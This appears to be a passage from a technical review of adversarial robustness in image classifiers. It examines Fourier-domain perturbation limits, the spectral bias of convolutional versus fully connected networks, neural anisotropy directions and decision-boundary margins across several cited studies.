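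In the closest recent work, *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) limit perturbations in a Gabor transform, which describes an image with short, overlapping wave packets instead of waves across the whole image. A single weighted limit covers all the packets, so an attacker can concentrate most of the perturbation in a few of them, which a Fourier-ℓ∞ limit would prevent. They made perturbations on one network and tested them on others. Among CIFAR-100 models from RobustBench, the Gabor attack succeeded 85.1% of the time on average, compared with 44.4% for AutoAttack and 46.0% for a Fourier-based version of PGD. The Fourier-based attack used a pixel-ℓ∞ limit, so it isn't a Fourier-ℓ∞ evaluation either.

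Kouni and colleagues made the limits comparable by giving the sets of allowed perturbations equal volume. The same method applies to the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm. For the same ε, each conjugate pair of coefficients ranges over a disc with π/2 times the area of the square that two pixels range over. On a 32×32 channel, a Fourier limit of about 6.4/255 therefore has the same volume as a pixel limit of 8/255, but the Fourier limit allows one pixel to change by about 204 grey levels instead of 8. Equal volume is a clear rule for choosing ε, but it does not make two attacks equally visible or equally hard to resist.

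### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment could start with a problem small enough for the linear theory to apply exactly, such as classifying 500 greyscale CIFAR-10 images from two classes, each with 1,024 pixels. If the images are linearly independent, a linear classifier can separate them, and convex optimisation gives the largest Fourier-ℓ∞ tolerance any linear classifier can reach. A two-layer linear convolutional network with full-width filters should approach that value, while a fully connected linear network should usually fall short.

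The researchers would then change one component at a time. They could add ReLU and more layers to both networks, then replace the convolutional network's full-width filters with 3×3 ones and add pooling. At every stage, both networks would train with the same loss and optimiser until they classified all 500 images correctly. This would remove the problem of unequal accuracy, since the theory concerns the training images.

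For each image, a search would find the smallest ε at which an attack succeeds. It would use many iterations, several starting points, and a projection that keeps the perturbed image within both the Fourier limit and the pixel range. The same search with a Fourier-ℓ1 attack would test the other half of the prediction. For the nonlinear networks, half the smallest Fourier-ℓ∞ distance between two images of opposite classes is an upper limit on the tolerance.

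If the convolutional network still had the higher Fourier-ℓ∞ tolerance and the lower Fourier-ℓ1 tolerance after adding ReLU and small filters, the linear prediction would hold for a realistic design. If the difference disappeared at some stage, the linear theory would stop working at the last component added. Repeating the final comparison on all ten classes, with several random seeds, would test whether the result also holds for ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers.

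## Do nonlinear convolutional networks learn sparser spectra than fully connected ones?

Nonlinear convolutional networks seem to learn sparser spectra than fully connected ones when their filters are as wide as the image, but not when the filters are small, as they are in practice. Most of the evidence comes from Ortega Caro and colleagues, who trained both kinds of network on the same photographs. They posted a preprint in 2020 and later revised it. The journal version, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), includes more data sets and lists the first author's surname as Caro.

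### Four ways to build a layer

Ortega Caro and colleagues compared four kinds of hidden layer:

- fully connected, with 3,072 units;
- full-width convolution, with 32 filters as large as the image;
- bounded-width convolution, with 32 small filters;
- locally connected, which also applies small filters at every position but learns separate weights for each position.

The locally connected layer is the useful control because it differs from bounded-width convolution only in not sharing weights across positions. Comparing the two separates the effect of a small filter from the effect of reusing that filter across the image.

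Each network had one or three hidden layers, with ReLU or no activation function. The researchers trained them on CIFAR-10 for at least 40 epochs (passes through the training images), tuned only the learning rate, and kept each network from its most accurate epoch. They multiplied a linear network's layers to get its end-to-end predictor, and used the input gradient for ReLU networks. They also attacked every network with PGD and took the Fourier transform of the perturbations.

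The table gives average Fourier-ℓ1 norms for linear networks with one hidden layer and for ReLU networks. The last two columns give test accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Linear: predictor | Linear: perturbation | ReLU: perturbation | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 2,232 | 506 | 534 | 41 | 52 |
| Full-width | 1,598 | 376 | 405 | 41 | 52 |
| Bounded-width | 2,623 | 556 | 665 | 41 | 63 |
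| Locally connected | – | – | 588 | 35 | 54 |

As predicted, full-width filters gave lower norms than the fully connected network, by 28% for the linear predictor and by 24% for the perturbations against the ReLU network. Also as the theory predicts, increasing the depth to three hidden layers reduced the norm of the perturbations against the linear full-width network from 376 to 265, while the norm hardly changed for the fully connected network.

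Small filters gave the opposite result, with norms higher than those of the fully connected networks by 18% for the linear predictor and 24% for the ReLU perturbations. Standard deep networks had similar norms, at 627 for ResNet18 and 651 for VGG19.

Two captions in the preprint contradict these numbers. According to the caption of the nonlinear table, full-width and bounded-width networks both produce perturbations with smaller Fourier-ℓ1 norms, but 665 is larger than 534. The same claim appears in the caption of the linear table, about the predictors of convolutional models in general, but 2,623 is larger than 2,232. Anyone who read only the captions would wrongly conclude that the theory had passed a test on realistic filters.

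The raw norms grow during training, whereas the theory compares predictors after rescaling them. Dividing each Fourier-ℓ1 norm by the matching Fourier-ℓ2 norm roughly removes the scale. The resulting ratios are 4.1 for the fully connected predictor, 2.9 for the full-width one and 5.2 for the bounded-width one, and 24, 20 and 27 for the corresponding ReLU perturbations. The order is the same as for the raw norms. The gap between the bounded-width and fully connected predictors is less certain than the gap between the fully connected and full-width ones, since the reported spreads (±331 and ±166) are large compared with the difference of 391. But nothing here suggests that small filters make a predictor sparser than a fully connected one.

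### Does the perturbation reveal the predictor?

The nonlinear table contains only perturbations, so how much it tells us about sparse predictors depends on how closely the perturbation's spectrum matches the predictor's. They match rather poorly. Ortega Caro and colleagues report rank correlations between the two spectra of 0.24 to 0.35 in linear networks and 0.28 to 0.50 in nonlinear ones.

The low figures for linear networks seem odd because the weights alone determine the best attack on them. The attack's norm is probably part of the explanation. Under a pixel-ℓ∞ limit, the best attack keeps only the sign of each weight, which can greatly change the spectrum. The fully connected predictor (3, 1, 1, 1)/12 from the earlier four-pixel example uses all four frequencies. Its weights are all positive, so the best pixel-ℓ∞ attack subtracts the same amount from every pixel, a perturbation with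 only one active frequency. An ℓ2 attack would have kept the predictor's spectrum. Having ten classes complicates this further, because the attack depends on the difference between two classes' weights, and the closest wrong class varies from image to image.

A low Fourier-ℓ1 norm in the perturbations is therefore only indirect evidence of a sparse predictor. Caro and colleagues also plot the norms of the predictors themselves, using the gradient in place of the weights for nonlinear networks. They report that fully connected and full-width ReLU networks follow the pattern from linear theory. The Fourier-ℓ1 norm of the full-width networks changes with depth, while the ℓ2 norm of the fully connected ones does not. They don't tabulate these values or include small filters in the comparison.

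### How close were these networks to the theorem's conditions?

The theorem assumes that a linear classifier can separate the training data, but the linear networks reached 41% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The theorem also describes the end of a very long training run, whereas the researchers picked the epoch with the best accuracy, which may come much earlier. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, while Gunasekar and colleagues studied networks with one output. They pointed out that even a two-layer fully connected network minimises a different quantity when it has several outputs, namely the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values of the weight matrix.

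Jagadeesan and colleagues used a setup closer to the theorem's conditions. They chose small two-class problems that a linear classifier could separate, 0 versus 1 from MNIST and automobiles versus dogs from CIFAR-10, with a few hundred images at most. They trained two-layer linear convolutional networks from tiny initial weights until the loss was 0.000001. On MNIST, the predictor's spectrum was not sparse with 1×1 filters, somewhat sparse with 3×3 filters, and very sparse with 28×28 filters. They also saw some sparsity on CIFAR-10 with 3×3 filters.

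This is hard to reconcile with the bounded-width result of Ortega Caro and colleagues, in which small filters produced the least sparse spectra. The training regime may explain the conflict. If small filters favour sparsity only weakly, the effect might appear after long training on separable data but not after 40 epochs on all of CIFAR-10. The conflict may also arise because Jagadeesan and colleagues judged sparsity from pictures of the predictors, and compared small filters with 1×1 filters instead of with a fully connected network. In theory, 1×1 filters and fully connected networks have the same bias, because with a single input channel a 1×1 filter only rescales the image, so training minimises the ℓ2 norm.

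They also trained ReLU networks on MNIST and recorded the total squared weight that each needed, after scaling the smallest training score to 1. The results were close to those for linear networks:

| Filter size | Linear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 10.3 | 11.4 |
| 3×3 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| 8×8 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 16×16 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| 28×28 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

So one ReLU layer did not much change how filter width affects the weights needed on this easy task. But the totals do not show which frequencies the ReLU networks used.

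### Hiding a signal in the spectrum

Ortega Caro and colleagues also tested the bias without using attacks. They gave each class its own random pattern in Fourier space and added it to every training and test image of that class. A network that learns these patterns can classify the images without using the objects in them. If convolutional networks are biased toward predictors with few active frequencies, they should learn a pattern confined to a few frequencies more easily than fully connected networks do.

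In one version, each Fourier coefficient had a 10% chance of belonging to the pattern. The ReLU networks then reached these test accuracies, shown beside the accuracies listed for ReLU networks on ordinary CIFAR-10:

| Network | Ordinary images | With hidden pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 52% | 54.9% |
| Full-width | 52% | 87.2% |
| Bounded-width | 63% | 97.8% |

The fully connected network hardly used the pattern, while both convolutional networks used it heavily. I think this is the best evidence in the preprint that a convolutional bias persists when ReLU is added.

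This experiment is weaker evidence that the bias is towards sparsity. The bounded-width network did best, although its perturbations had the least sparse spectrum in the other experiment. About four fifths of the frequencies in a 32×32 image lie more than eight cycles from zero, so a random tenth of the coefficients falls mostly at middle and high frequencies. A network that was merely good at picking up fine detail would also have done well. Caro and colleagues left this version out of the journal paper.

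They kept a second version that confines the pattern to a ring of low, middle or high frequencies. The networks here were linear, and the table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Hidden layers | No pattern | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width | 1 | 39.8 | 100.0 | 41.0 | 41.4 |
| Full-width | 3 | 40.1 | 100.0 | 39.8 | 41.0 |
| Bounded-width | 1 | 41.8 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
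| Bounded-width | 3 | 42.5 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 98.5 |
| Locally connected | 1 | 40.7 | 100.0 | 44.4 | 46.2 |
| Locally connected | 3 | 42.2 | 100.0 | 47.4 | 54.7 |

Every network learned the low-frequency pattern, but only the three-layer network with small shared filters fully used the high-frequency one. The others stayed between 41% and 55% at high frequencies.

These networks are linear, so the three-layer network computes one weight vector per class. A full-width network can represent the same vectors but did not learn them, so the result reflects training rather than what each network can represent.

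That failure also shows that training was far from the theorem's limit. With the pattern added, a linear classifier could separate the classes almost perfectly, so a full-width network trained for long enough should have done so too, but it reached only 41% accuracy. The experiment therefore measures which patterns each architecture learns quickly, while the theorem describes what training eventually converges to.

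The low ring is also sparser than the high ring. If the researchers took 16 cycles as the maximum frequency, the low ring contains 28 frequencies and the high ring about 140. A network biased toward sparse spectra might therefore learn the low pattern more easily, even without a bias toward low frequencies. Using the same number of frequencies in each ring would have avoided this problem.

### Do small filters push energy to high frequencies?

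Caro and colleagues explain the success of small filters with the Fourier uncertainty principle, according to which a pattern cannot be concentrated in a small region of space and in a narrow band of frequencies at the same time. For a filter w, a set of positions S and a set of frequencies Ω, the version in the preprint's proof is

‖w outside S‖₂ + ‖F(w) outside Ω‖₂ ≥ C · ‖w‖₂

where C depends only on S and Ω. A small filter is zero outside S, so the first term vanishes. If Ω is the low band, some of the filter's energy must then lie at higher frequencies.

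The inequality holds, but it gives only a minimum for the energy outside the band, and that minimum may be small. It also holds when Ω is the high band, and then it shows that a small filter must have some energy at low frequencies. A filter that averages three neighbouring pixels is as local as any other three-pixel filter, and on a row of eight pixels, 86% of its energy lies at the constant and the broadest wave.

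The step from one filter to a whole network contains a mistake. The proof bounds the low band's share of the end-to-end predictor by the product of its shares in the separate layers, with each share measured as a fraction of ℓ2 length. For the three-pixel average, the low band (the constant and the broadest wave) has a share of 0.93. Two such layers should then have a share of at most 0.86, but the actual share is 0.99. The bound fails because the length of a product of spectra is usually smaller than the product of their lengths. In this example, depth strengthens the preference for low frequencies, which is the opposite of the theorem's conclusion.

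A symmetry argument shows that small filters alone cannot bias a linear network towards high frequencies. In any linear convolutional network on wrap-around images with even sides, we can flip the signs of the weights in a checkerboard pattern in every layer. This swaps low and high frequencies without changing the filter sizes or the total squared weight. A predictor that depended on average brightness, for example, now depends on the finest checkerboard pattern. For any filter size, a high-frequency predictor therefore needs exactly as much squared weight as its low-frequency counterpart. If training minimises squared weight, any preference between the two must come from the images.

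Jagadeesan and colleagues worked out the smallest case in full. For a two-layer network with filters of two pixels on a row of N, the squared weight needed to produce w is

2√N · √( min over α of Σₖ |F(w)[k]|² / (1 + α cos(2πk/N)) ), with α between −1 and 1

For a constant predictor of length 1, the best α is close to 1, and the minimum approaches 1/2. For the finest stripes, also of length 1, the best α is close to −1, and the minimum is again 1/2. For a wave halfway up the spectrum, the cosine is zero, so the sum is 1 whatever α is. The sum is also 1 for an equal mixture of the constant and the finest stripes. Two-pixel filters are therefore biased toward predictors at one end of the spectrum or the other, and against mixtures of both ends. The training data determine which end, and Yun and colleagues found the same kind of switch when training on a single example.

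The formula is messy even for two-pixel filters, and tidy formulas may not exist for larger ones. *Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks* (2021) extends the full-width theorem to networks with other built-in symmetries, but its discussion leaves small filters and nonlinear activations as open problems.

### What the measurements show about filter size

The measurements are stronger evidence than the proof. Caro and colleagues trained networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 with filters of 3, 7, 9, 11, 15, 21 and 32 pixels and averaged the results of five models. The share of the predictor's energy above a fixed cutoff fell steadily as the filters grew, and the effect was stronger with three hidden layers than with one. The cutoff was arbitrary, but a steady trend over seven sizes is harder to dismiss than a single comparison between small and full-width filters.

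They also computed the half-power frequency, below which half of the energy lies, for networks trained on five data sets. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, convolutional networks with small filters had higher half-power frequencies than full-width networks, both in their predictors and in the perturbations against them. This pattern did not hold on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. The preprint had reported no difference between linear networks on MNIST, which the researchers attributed to the digits being made mostly of low frequencies.

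The journal paper's abstract nevertheless describes the effect as independent of the training data. This is hard to reconcile with the MNIST results, or with the paper's statement that the trend holds where images contain useful high-frequency features. If filter size alone were enough to shift energy to higher frequencies, it should have done so on MNIST too. We would expect the effect to depend on the data from the symmetry argument.

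The frequency content of natural images could explain the difference between full-width and small filters, even if small filters have no bias toward high frequencies. Natural images are strongest at low frequencies, so a network biased toward few active frequencies will often settle on low ones. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that small filters have a bias closer to the ℓ2 norm, which would spread the predictor over more of the spectrum. This explanation is incomplete because a fully connected linear network has exactly the ℓ2 bias, so small filters should fall between it and full-width filters. In the norms that Ortega Caro and colleagues measured, the fully connected network fell between small and full-width filters instead.

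### Sharing weights across positions

The locally connected networks show that small filters need weight sharing to have their full effect. In the ReLU networks, the Fourier-ℓ1 norm of the perturbations was 534 with full connections, 588 with small unshared filters, and 665 with small shared filters. It was only 405 with shared full-width filters, so sharing can make a spectrum either sparser or more spread out, depending on filter width.

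The hidden patterns gave a larger difference. On average over the middle and high rings, the pattern raised accuracy by 32 percentage points in bounded-width networks and by 7 in locally connected ones. (The text of the journal paper gives about 13 for the latter, which disagrees with its table.) The uncertainty principle applies to each filter, shared or unshared, so it cannot explain this gap.

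Speed of learning might explain the difference between the two kinds of network. A shared weight receives the error signal from every position in the image, while an unshared weight receives it from only one. A pattern of waves looks much the same everywhere, so the contributions to a shared filter can add up, and the network may learn the pattern in far fewer steps. Training both kinds of network for much longer would test this, since a difference caused by speed should shrink with time.

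Weight sharing can also lead to the sparsest spectrum possible. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) studied networks whose scores for an image stay the same when its content is shifted, for example because they average each channel over all positions before the final layer. They proved that a linear classifier with this property can use only the constant coefficient. They also trained networks on two images, a white dot and a black dot on grey. Fooling the fully connected network took a perturbation of ℓ2 length close to 1, but fooling the shift-invariant convolutional network took about 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels, which is 1/32 for a 32×32 image.

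In this case, a nonlinear convolutional network does learn a sparser spectrum than a nonlinear fully connected one. The fully connected network relies on the dot, which contains every frequency equally, while the convolutional network relies only on average brightness, which is frequency zero. But the cause is the averaging over positions, which would have the same effect under any training method. The averaging also favours frequency zero, whereas Caro and colleagues associate shared filters with high frequencies.

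On real images, Singla and colleagues found that fully connected networks were more robust than shift-invariant convolutional ones on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. Making the convolutional networks less shift-invariant improved their robustness on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Differences between convolutional and fully connected networks can therefore include an effect of pooling that is unrelated to gradient descent.

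### Accuracy and attack success

Among the ReLU networks, the bounded-width one was 11 percentage points more accurate than the fully connected one, and ResNet18 reached 92%. These differences matter because when Ortega Caro and colleagues attacked ResNet18 at successive stages of training, the perturbations moved from low to higher frequencies as accuracy improved. A network that has learned more might therefore have higher-frequency perturbations whatever its architecture. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the three main linear networks all scored 41% and came out in the same order. Accuracy also doesn't confound the comparison between the full-width and fully connected ReLU networks, because both scored 52%.

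None of these differences made a network hard to attack. With a pixel-ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and 1,000 steps, PGD succeeded on 100% of images for every fully connected, locally connected and convolutional network, linear or not. The architecture changed what the perturbation looked like, but success rates at this perturbation limit can't be used to rank the networks by robustness.

We cannot rank the two networks by their perturbation norms either, because PGD limited the change to each pixel and did not try to keep the Fourier-ℓ1 norm low. Successful perturbations had an average Fourier-ℓ1 norm of 405 on the full-width convolutional ReLU network and 534 on the fully connected one. That difference is consistent with the predicted weakness of convolutional networks under a Fourier-ℓ1 limit, but much smaller perturbations might have fooled either network, and an attack that minimises the norm directly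 could reverse the order.

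## Does the architecture favour some directions before training begins?

The spectra compared so far came from trained networks, so they reflect the combined effects of architecture, training and data. To isolate the effect of architecture, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, trained networks on artificial data with only one useful direction. Common convolutional networks learned the task easily for some directions and failed for others, and their random weights before training were enough to predict which.

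### One useful direction among 1,024

Each artificial image is

x = ε·y·v + w

where y is the class, +1 or −1 with equal chance, and v is a direction of length 1. The noise w is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in every direction except v. In the main experiment, ε was 1 and σ was 3, with 10,000 greyscale training images of 32×32 pixels and as many test images.

The inner product of an image with v is exactly +1 or −1, so a linear classifier can classify every image correctly. But the signal is easy to miss because its squared length is 1, while the noise has an average squared length of 9 × 1,023 = 9,207.

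Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues set v to one Fourier direction after another and trained LeNet, VGG, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 each time. The paper shows the test accuracies only as coloured maps, without values. Even DenseNet-121 generalised for only a few directions. All networks except LeNet reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images, so where they failed on the test images, they had memorised noise. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, was perfect in every direction at every noise level.

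Without noise, every network except LeNet also generalised in every direction. Even at σ = 0.5, some frequencies still took far more training steps than others to reach a small loss.

Like logistic regression, a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 500 units generalised perfectly in every direction tested. The network is a slightly fairer comparison because it has about a million weights, whereas logistic regression has only about 1,000, so it can't memorise 10,000 random labels and has to find v. We should expect the network to do equally well in every direction, because rotating the images has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights. If those weights start from a normal distribution, they are equally likely to point in any direction, so the choice of v makes no difference on average.

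### Finding the directions without training

Neural anisotropy directions are an ordered set of perpendicular input directions, ranked by how readily an architecture learns to separate classes along them. Training a network for every possible direction would take far too long, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues looked at a much smaller task. The network has to tell apart just two images, x and x + v. For a short v, its output f changes between them by about ⟨v, ∇f(x)⟩. Averaging the square of this change over random initial weights gives

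average of ⟨v, ∇f(x)⟩² = vᵀCv, where C = average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ

By Markov's inequality, the share of random networks whose squared change is at least η is at most vᵀCv/η. If vᵀCv is small, few random networks separate the two images, and training must change the network more to do so. The bound is only an upper limit, so a large vᵀCv does not guarantee that learning will be easy.

A network with two input pixels shows how C relates to learning speed. Let

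f(x) = a(x₁ + x₂) + 0.1·b(x₁ − x₂)

where a and b start as random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. This network can compute any weighted sum of the two pixels. Its C has two eigenvectors, (1, 1)/√2 with eigenvalue 2 and (1, −1)/√2 with eigenvalue 0.02. Under squared error, gradient descent also adjusts the predictor 100 times more slowly along the second direction, for the same slope of the loss. If the training images contain noise along (1, 1) that happens to match the labels, the network will fit that noise long before it finds a true signal along (1, −1).

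For a real architecture, the procedure has three steps:

1. Draw many sets of initial weights.
2. Estimate the input gradient of each resulting network at one image.
3. Compute the eigenvectors of C and sort them by eigenvalue, largest first.

The gradient estimate is unusually coarse. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues raised and lowered each input value by 100 and divided the difference between the two outputs by 200, because exact gradients did not give meaningful results. The directions therefore describe how the network responds over large distances, not just its slope at one image.

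The directions differ between architectures, and many are not single waves. Each of the first few for ResNet-18 combines several separate frequencies, and those for DenseNet-121 are not ordered from low to high frequency. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues repeated the artificial task with these directions in place of Fourier waves, accuracy fell steadily from the first direction to the last, whereas it had not fallen steadily with frequency in the Fourier version. The decline was steepest for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, the more accurate architectures on ImageNet.

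With enough training images, ResNet-18 learned the task perfectly in every direction. The architecture therefore makes some directions harder to learn, but not impossible.

### Why this is not the convergence theorem

The theorem on linear convolutional networks describes the weights in the limit of infinite training, whereas C describes them before training begins. For the networks the theorem covers, the two descriptions are completely different.

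Suppose all the weights start as independent random numbers with mean zero and equal variance within each layer. A filter with n weights of variance s multiplies frequency k by H(k), and the average of |H(k)|² is n·s for every k. The final layer's weights also have equal variance at every frequency. C is therefore a multiple of the identity matrix, for filters of any width and networks of any depth. The network favours no frequency at the start, so the bias the theorem describes has to develop during training.

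This calculation leaves out pooling. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that removing the pooling layers from their networks made accuracy nearly equal across frequencies. The calculation also suggests that the difference Caro and colleagues measured between linear networks with small and full-width filters arose during training.

An experiment could separate the two causes by tracking a network's spectrum during training. An initial preference should matter most early in training and when data are scarce, while the bias that the theorem describes should grow as training continues.

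### The same directions on CIFAR-10

Two experiments test the directions on real photographs. In the first, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues hid a code for the class in every CIFAR-10 training image. They replaced the image's content along two neighbouring neural anisotropy directions with +0.05 or −0.05 in particular colour channels. A network can fit the training set using the code alone, but the code does not help it classify the unaltered test images.

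ResNet-18 had very low test accuracy when the code lay along the first directions, but generalised almost as if the code were absent when it lay along the last ones. The network seems to have used the earliest directions that were sufficient to separate the training images and ignored the rest.

In the second experiment, they wrote each image as a sum of neural anisotropy directions and reversed the order of the coefficients, so that the content along the first direction moved to the last, and so on. The reversal loses no information, and the networks still reached almost zero training error. Their test accuracy was much lower than on ordinary images, so the architectures' preferences appear to suit photographs.

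These experiments measure what a network learns, not how easily an attack can change its predictions. A network that relies on a direction should be sensitive to changes along it, but the size of the smallest change that alters a prediction also depends on how far apart the classes are.

### What the data contribute

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, used an attack called DeepFool to find the shortest perturbation, in ℓ2 length, that changes a network's prediction while staying within a chosen set of directions. This length is the margin in those directions, so a small margin means the network is highly fragile to perturbations along them.

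The first experiment used a fully connected network, which has no built-in preference for certain directions that could confound the result. The artificial data had 100 dimensions, only one of which carried class information, and the network classified all the test points correctly.

| Directions the perturbation may use | Median margin |
|---|---|
| The useful direction | 2.5 |
| The 99 other directions | 12.4 |
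| Three directions among those 99 | 102.0 |
| Three random directions | 27.9 |

The margin is smallest along the useful direction. The margins in other directions are large but finite, so the network was still somewhat sensitive to the useless directions. (The printed formula places the classes at ±5, which would put a boundary halfway between them at distance 5 from each. But the paper gives an expected margin of 2.5, which suggests that the classes were 5 apart.)

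The three random directions gave an intermediate value because each contained a little of the useful one. Measurements in a badly chosen basis can therefore hide the difference between fragile and robust directions. For photographs, the researchers used the discrete cosine transform, which resembles the Fourier transform but uses only real cosines. They compared frequency bands that all contained the same number of waves, which avoids the problem of unequal bands in Faghri and colleagues' low-frequency and high-frequency attacks.

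Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10 the margins were more even. The ImageNet result broadly agrees with the heat maps, which also show sensitivity to low and middle frequencies.

To test whether the data caused this pattern, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies. This fits the linear theory, in which the training data determine the active frequencies. The new curves did not exactly mirror the old ones, however, so the architecture may also have an effect.

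A second test removed information instead of moving it. The researchers kept only the lowest quarter of the cosine coefficients in the CIFAR-10 training images, 16×16 out of 32×32, and trained a DenseNet-121 on the result. Its margins at high frequencies became very large, but it still classified 89.7% of ordinary test images correctly, about three percentage points below normal. A network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 classified only 27.5% of the filtered images correctly, so removing the fine detail had moved most of them across its decision boundaries.

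Fine-tuning an ordinary network on filtered images for a few epochs, at a small learning rate, was enough to make it insensitive to high frequencies. I think the filtering experiments are the best evidence here that the data shape a network's fragility, because the architecture and training method stayed the same.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues concluded that networks create boundaries only where they find class information. But a network can miss class information that is present, as DenseNet-121 did on artificial images whose single useful direction was one it disfavoured. The same may have happened with real images in MNIST. Removing their high frequencies did not lower accuracy, and the researchers acknowledged that those frequencies might contain information that the networks never used.

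Another of their experiments bears on whether nonlinear networks find the most robust classifier. The data had two useful directions. Along one, the classes alternated in layers 10 units apart, so a boundary halfway between layers would have a margin of 5. Along the other, a single flat boundary separated the classes with a margin of at most ε. For ε below 0.2, a fully connected network used the alternating layers. Above 0.5, it switched to the flat boundary, even though the layers offered a more robust boundary with a margin several times larger.

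### Does the preference persist through training?

In *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024) propose the Geometric Invariance Hypothesis, which holds that the initial preference restricts training throughout. They average the matrix C over many inputs as well as random weights, call it the average geometry of an architecture, and follow it during training. Under the hypothesis, C changes very little in directions where it was weak at the start. They describe this as a matter of degree, with slower change where the initial sensitivity is smaller.

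The opening example extends the artificial task to curved boundaries. Points from two classes lie on two concentric circles in a plane, and every other dimension contains only noise. A fully connected network learned to separate the circles in any plane, but a ResNet-18 rarely did so in a randomly chosen one. The ResNet-18 succeeded when both axes of the plane lay along directions of high initial sensitivity. When one axis did not, the network reduced the training loss by fitting noise in other dimensions.

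The paper's theorems cover only the first instant of training. Let S be the sum of xxᵀ over the training images. For a wide fully connected network with one ReLU layer and a high-dimensional input, the initial change in C is proportional to S. For a wide linear convolutional network that averages over all positions, the initial change is proportional to CSC, which is S filtered through the existing preference.

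These results are more limited than they may seem. If a linear network's filters visit every position and wrap around the edges, and the network then averages over positions, it responds only to overall brightness and can't change in any other direction. The theorems also don't account for the sign of the change. In the linear regression example, the initial change is negative because the random starting weights carry no information about the labels, and training first shrinks them where the data vary most.

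The evidence for later training is experimental. Movahedi and colleagues trained networks on randomly labelled random images that varied mostly along either the architecture's sensitive directions or its insensitive ones. The average geometry changed far less during training on the images that varied along insensitive directions. However, they measured change by the correlation between successive matrices, which depends mainly on the largest entries. If the sensitivity is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a tenfold increase in the smaller value lowers the correlation by only 0.004. Part of the result may therefore come from how they measured change.

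Tests of what the networks learned avoid that problem. In one, the label of a CIFAR-10 image depended on its component along a single direction. LeNet, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, all without normalisation layers, reached 100% training accuracy for every direction. Their test accuracy fell as the eigenvalue of CSC for that direction decreased, and it fell sooner when the labelling rule was quadratic or sinusoidal instead of linear.

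This test also has a weakness, because the researchers added equally strong noise in every direction before computing the labels, while natural images vary much less at high frequencies. Labels based on a direction with little image content are therefore harder for any classifier to predict. An appendix also covers data that vary equally in every direction, where this should not matter.

In a third test, the networks could classify the data using either a simple feature or a complicated one. A flat boundary separated the classes along one direction, and two other directions contained the concentric circles. The networks used the simple feature when it lay along a sensitive direction, but relied increasingly on the circles as the simple feature was moved to less sensitive directions. The networks' initial preference for certain directions could thus outweigh their usual tendency to learn simple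 rules first.

Together these results make it likely that the preference survives well into training, at least when data are limited. They do not show that it survives for single waves, because the experiments used each architecture's eigenvectors rather than Fourier directions. The low-pass experiments show that sensitivity can change quickly when the data change.

*On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti, 2026) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that neural anisotropy directions persist through training. It extends the idea to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. For these models, it predicts the opposite order, with data easiest to learn along directions where the untrained network's output varies least. The iDDPM U-Net, a widely used design, also had trouble with low-frequency data, so an architecture's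 preference depends on the task as well as on its layers.

### Adversarial examples in random networks

Even a network with random weights, whose predictions are meaningless, can have adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that for most random convolutional networks, a perturbation of ℓ2 length of order ‖x‖/√d changes the predicted class, where x is the input and d is the number of values in it. For a 32×32 colour image, 1/√d is about 1.8%, but the theorem leaves the constant factor unspecified. The result holds with probability at least 95% for inputs whose values are mostly not close to zero, and one step of gradient descent is enough to find the perturbation.

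The perturbation length in the theorem cannot be shortened in general, except by a constant factor, because a random linear classifier w has a score of about ‖w‖·‖x‖/√d, and changing its sign takes a perturbation of length about ‖x‖/√d. Earlier proofs gave the same order of length for random fully connected networks, so the theorem gives no reason to expect convolutional networks to be more fragile than those in the ℓ2 norm.

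The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers, wrap-around convolutions and a fully connected final layer. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes ReLU but allows smoothed versions of it. The number of channels must not grow too much from layer to layer, and the number of input channels must increase with the logarithm of the image size. Photographs have three channels however large they are, so they do not fit this last condition well.

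The theorem does not single out any Fourier direction, although its proof uses Fourier analysis. A convolution acts on each frequency separately, so Daniely and Mehalel split one large random matrix into a small block per frequency. If a layer has sufficiently more input channels than output channels, then with probability at least 99% the singular values of all the blocks lie between the same two constants. In these random layers, the maximum amplification at one frequency is therefore at most a constant factor larger than at any other.

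The successful perturbation follows the network's gradient, which may contain many frequencies. Strong fragility to particular waves would therefore have to come mostly from training, the data, or components that the theorem leaves out, such as pooling.

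## Does downsampling make convolutional networks fragile in Fourier directions?

Random convolutional layers amplify all frequencies to a similar degree, but that result leaves out downsampling. Most convolutional networks shrink the image as they process it, which can turn fine stripes into broad ones. An attacker might exploit this by adding fine stripes that a person hardly notices. But when researchers removed the effect from networks with ordinary training, robustness to strong attacks barely improved. The larger gains came from preventing failures in a form of adversarial training that takes little compute, or from changes that did more than correct the sampling.

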